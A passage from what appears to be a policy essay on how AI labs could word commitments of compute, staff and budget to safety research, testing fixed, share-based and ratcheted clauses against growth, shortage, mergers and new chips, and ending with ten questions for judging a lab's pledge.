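| Lab replaces half its chips with GB200s | 176,500 | 35,300 (20%) | 20,000 (11.3%) | 14,000–35,300 (7.9–20%) | The result depends on the conversion ratio |
| Compute falls 30% | 70,000 | 20,000 (28.6%) | 20,000 (28.6%) | 9,800–14,000 (14–20%) | All other work loses 37.5% of its compute |
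| Safety methods become twice as efficient | 100,000 | 20,000 (20%) | 20,000 (20%) | 14,000–20,000 (14–20%) | The team may not need all its chips |

The fixed amount does as well as the model clause in three of the six events. It fails when the lab grows, which is the event labs should most expect. OpenAI went from 103,000 to 386,000 H100-equivalents in one year. Growth may slow a little. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI reaches 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, its capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year from 2025. At that rate, it would still triple about every 14 months.

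The plain share keeps up with growth only if the lab reads it broadly. On the narrow reading, a lab that triples its compute and relabels half its research as internal inference owes 21,000 H100-equivalents, barely more than the fixed amount would require. The lab could relabel the work without lying, because even Dean and Larsen count some research jobs as internal inference.

These figures also make both rival commitments look stronger than they are, because neither defines safety. The imaginary lab from earlier, whose safety share was 23% under a loose definition and 5% under a strict one, would already meet both, but it would have to quadruple its safety research to meet the model clause.

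### Where the model clause does badly

The worst case for the model clause is a compute shortage. If the total falls from 100,000 to 70,000, safety keeps its 20,000 and everything else gets 50,000 instead of 80,000. If the lab has also promised 30,000 to customers, the rest of its research drops from 50,000 to 20,000, a cut of 60%. The plain share, read generously, would leave 26,000 for that research. The lab can't reduce the commitment quickly, because an amendment takes at least 90 days and can't apply to the current quarter.

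The ratchet also burdens labs that grow temporarily. If the lab rents 50,000 extra H100s for one quarter, its floor rises to 30,000 and stays there after the lease ends. Exempting short leases would be worse, because short-term capacity made up about half of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending in the third quarter of 2026. A drafter who finds the ratchet too harsh can lower the cap instead. With a cap of 25%, safety work would keep 17,500 H100-equivalents in the shortage.

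A lab can create its own shortage of computing capacity by renting some out. SpaceX now rents part of its capacity to other companies, including Anthropic and Google. Under the model clause, a lab that did this would keep its old floor, since only a sale lowers it. That seems right, because the lab can take its chips back when the lease ends.

When compute triples, the safety team may not have enough people to use its new chips well. In Greenblatt's formula for research progress, tripling compute with the same staff speeds up progress by only 64%. A lab that expects to grow quickly should therefore add the staff promise described below.

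The merger clause allows total safety compute to fall if the rival gave safety a larger share of its compute than the lab did. Suppose the rival had 40,000 H100-equivalents and gave 12,000 to safety. The two labs together gave safety 32,000 before the merger, but the new floor is only 28,000. An extra sentence could fix this by requiring the first floor after a merger to be at least the two labs' combined safety compute before it.

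New chips are a problem because no single ratio for converting them to H100-equivalents is right for every job. GB200s can do 4-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 8-bit, and H100s have no 4-bit mode, so a GB200 is worth about five H100s for a job that can use 4-bit arithmetic. If the lab delivered safety's 35,300 H100-equivalents entirely in old chips, the team's real share for such jobs would be less than 12%. Requiring the safety team's mix of chips to match the lab's mostly prevents this, since a team with 20% of each type has 20% of the total under any ratio.

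If safety methods become twice as efficient, the team can run twice as many experiments, which is usually what outsiders want. But if it has no further use for the chips, 10,000 H100-equivalents would sit idle, wasting about $175 million a year at $2 per chip-hour. Letting the team save compute, as suggested earlier, would help for only one quarter, because a team that needs half its share would reach the 10-point limit by the end of it. Unused compute beyond that limit should go to outside researchers.

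### A version for staff

A lab that prefers to promise people could replace the share and ratchet clauses with this:

> Every quarter, at least 10% of the company's technical staff work full time on the activities in Schedule B. Their number never falls below that of any earlier quarter. Together they can use at least 10% of the company's research compute, including compute for AI agents.

The last sentence is there because headcount measures less and less of the work. IT之家 reported that Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and about 26% in August. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI in mid-August was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025.

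The ratchet is useful for staffing too. If AI lets a lab shrink from 1,000 technical staff to 500, the percentage alone would let it cut its safety staff from 100 to 50. But unlike with compute, a lab can fall below its staffing commitment because people resign, as Superalignment's leaders did. The lab should have two quarters to fill a vacancy and should give the unspent salary to outside researchers.

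People still matter for oversight. Fortune reported that more than half of the successful OpenAI tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. At Anthropic, monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of these reach a human reviewer. If each review took half an hour, one person could do them all, so a promise of "enough staff to review every escalated case" would require only one reviewer. A promise that people will review 1% of flagged transcripts would require about 12 or 13 full-time reviewers at the same pace.

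### A version for money

The budget version needs more definitions:

> Every quarter, the company spends at least 5% of its operating expenses directly on the activities in Schedule B. The company values shares at their price on the day it grants them, and compute at its average cost across all contracts. It leaves out gains and losses on securities.

Operating expenses are a better denominator than profit, which can be negative, but they still include some non-cash items. Epoch AI counts share-based pay in its breakdown of AI companies' spending, and couldn't separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses. Five percent of Epoch's total for Anthropic in 2025 would have been $485 million, nearly twice the rough estimate given earlier for the company's safety compute that year.

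The rule on average cost stops the lab from charging its safety team short-term prices when chips are scarce. A dollar ratchet couldn't do that, because it protects spending rather than chips. A lab should therefore use a budget promise to supplement a compute promise or to cover outside grants, but not rely on it alone.

### Ten questions for judging a published pledge

1. What exactly does the lab count: chips, chip-hours, electrical power or dollars?
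2. What total is the percentage taken from, and does the lab publish it or let an auditor see it?
3. How much does safety get now, by the same definition? A promise below that level costs the lab nothing.
4. What would safety's share be if the lab's compute tripled? If the answer is a third of today's share, the pledge is a fixed amount.
5. What would happen if the lab's compute fell? A plain share falls with it, and a ratchet without a cap may be too strict to survive.
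6. Which activities count as safety? Look for a closed list, and for what the lab does with work that also improves capabilities.
7. When do researchers get the resources, and can other teams interrupt their jobs?
8. Who checks the figures, and can they publish a bad result without the lab's permission?
9. What does the lab owe if it falls short? It should at least have to make up the missing compute as a share of its new, larger total.
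10. Who has to agree before the lab can weaken the pledge, and how much notice must it give before ending it?

OpenAI's 2023 pledge is clear only about growth and shrinkage, and partly clear about which activities count.
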